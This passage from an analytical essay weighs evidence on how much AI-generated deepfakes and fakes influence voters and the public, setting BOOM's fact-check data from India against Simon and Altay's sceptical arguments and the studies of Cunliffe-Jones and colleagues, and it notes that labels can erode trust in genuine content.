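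If the same is true in India, BOOM's count could rise while the average AI fake becomes less convincing. The count is also a poor measure of AI-written text, which was absent from BOOM's 2024 cases.

Higher average scepticism doesn't protect everyone. Tech Policy Press's *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* describes a fake video of Iranian strikes that fooled an ambassador, although it mainly argues that policymakers worry too much about deepfakes and too little about text.

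### The dispute over influence

Chowdhury's annual report calls synthetic media "a primary instrument of influence". In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in detail against claims of this kind. They reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that many people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results.

Their main argument is that a false claim has no effect until someone sees it, and people have limited time. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of the essay, point out that false content was already cheap to make and easy to find, since an old picture with a new caption is enough. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to look for it because it supports what they already think. More AI fakes would therefore mostly displace other fakes, unless some of that demand was going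 unmet.

The fall in BOOM's other fact-checks can't settle this, because limited staff time could also explain it. The X study is better evidence against Simon and Altay, who see no good reason to expect higher demand for AI misinformation than for other kinds. AI posts received 12% more views and 16% more reposts than comparable misleading posts, which suggests that AI adds some appeal. The advantage is modest, though, and more reposts don't mean that more people believed the posts.

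The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* supports the sceptics. It examines the uses of AI in the 2024 elections collected by the magazine WIRED. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The collection includes only known cases, so it may leave out the most successful fakes.

Simon and Altay also argue that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the tool. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites Kalla and Broockman's 2017 analysis of 49 US field experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were very small. A single deepfake is unlikely to influence voters much more than hundreds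 of professional ads do.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the best reply to this argument. They say that repetition makes claims seem more believable and that attitudes may change over years. They cite Foos and Bischof's 2021 study of tabloid newspaper campaigns and Euroscepticism in England as evidence of a long-term effect, but acknowledge that such studies are rare. Simon and Altay respond that the effect of repetition disappears when people distrust the source. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, for example, belief rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Neither side has direct evidence about AI fakes here, since Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues extrapolate from newspapers, and Simon and Altay from advertisements and laboratory studies.

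The argument about trust is less convincing for BOOM's military deepfakes. Simon and Altay write that AI can improve the quality of content but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. A voice clone comes close to doing so by giving a claim the apparent authority of a real general or news anchor. Viewers may still distrust the account that posted it, and the person in the clip can deny it, as Manoj Bajpayee did, though a denial may not reach everyone who saw the fake.

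Simon and Altay also rely on mainstream news outlets as a safeguard, since people turn to a few familiar sources, which risk their reputations if they publish fakes. Their evidence that outlets show restraint comes from Western democracies, and the safeguard looks weaker in India, where several news channels passed off footage of Gaza as an Indian attack in May 2025. But that footage was genuine, which supports Simon and Altay's point that AI is often unnecessary to mislead people.

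Simon and Altay published their essay in July 2025, just before the sharp rise in BOOM's AI cases. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that AI did not cause the widespread disaster some people feared in 2024, but they reasonably warn against mistaking this for stability. Still, more fakes wouldn't by themselves refute Simon and Altay's argument about demand and persuasion. That would take evidence that the fakes changed what people believed or did.

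Some harms don't require mass persuasion. A scam can make money from a handful of victims, and BOOM's AI fact-checks in 2024 dealt with scams more often than with the general election. A fake can also matter because it reaches one powerful person. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues mention an African leader who contacted Emmanuel Macron after seeing an AI video about a coup in France. Simon and Altay's essay is about elections in democracies, so it doesn't show that fears about fraud, abuse or diplomatic crises are exaggerated.

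*Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the evidence on impact as mixed and criticises both alarmist and dismissive accounts. On voting, though, the sceptics have the stronger evidence. The word "primary" in Chowdhury's phrase is also hard to defend, because it implies that synthetic media has at least as much influence as most other methods. In the European experiment, AI made fake news barely more believable.

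People can also doubt content that is real. In the European experiment, participants did not judge 43% of the real items to be mostly or completely real. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, even when it was true or a human had written it. India's labelling rules could have a similar effect on genuine footage if platforms mislabel it. General suspicion also makes it easier to dismiss real evidence, such as the two authentic images of the demolition in Varanasi.
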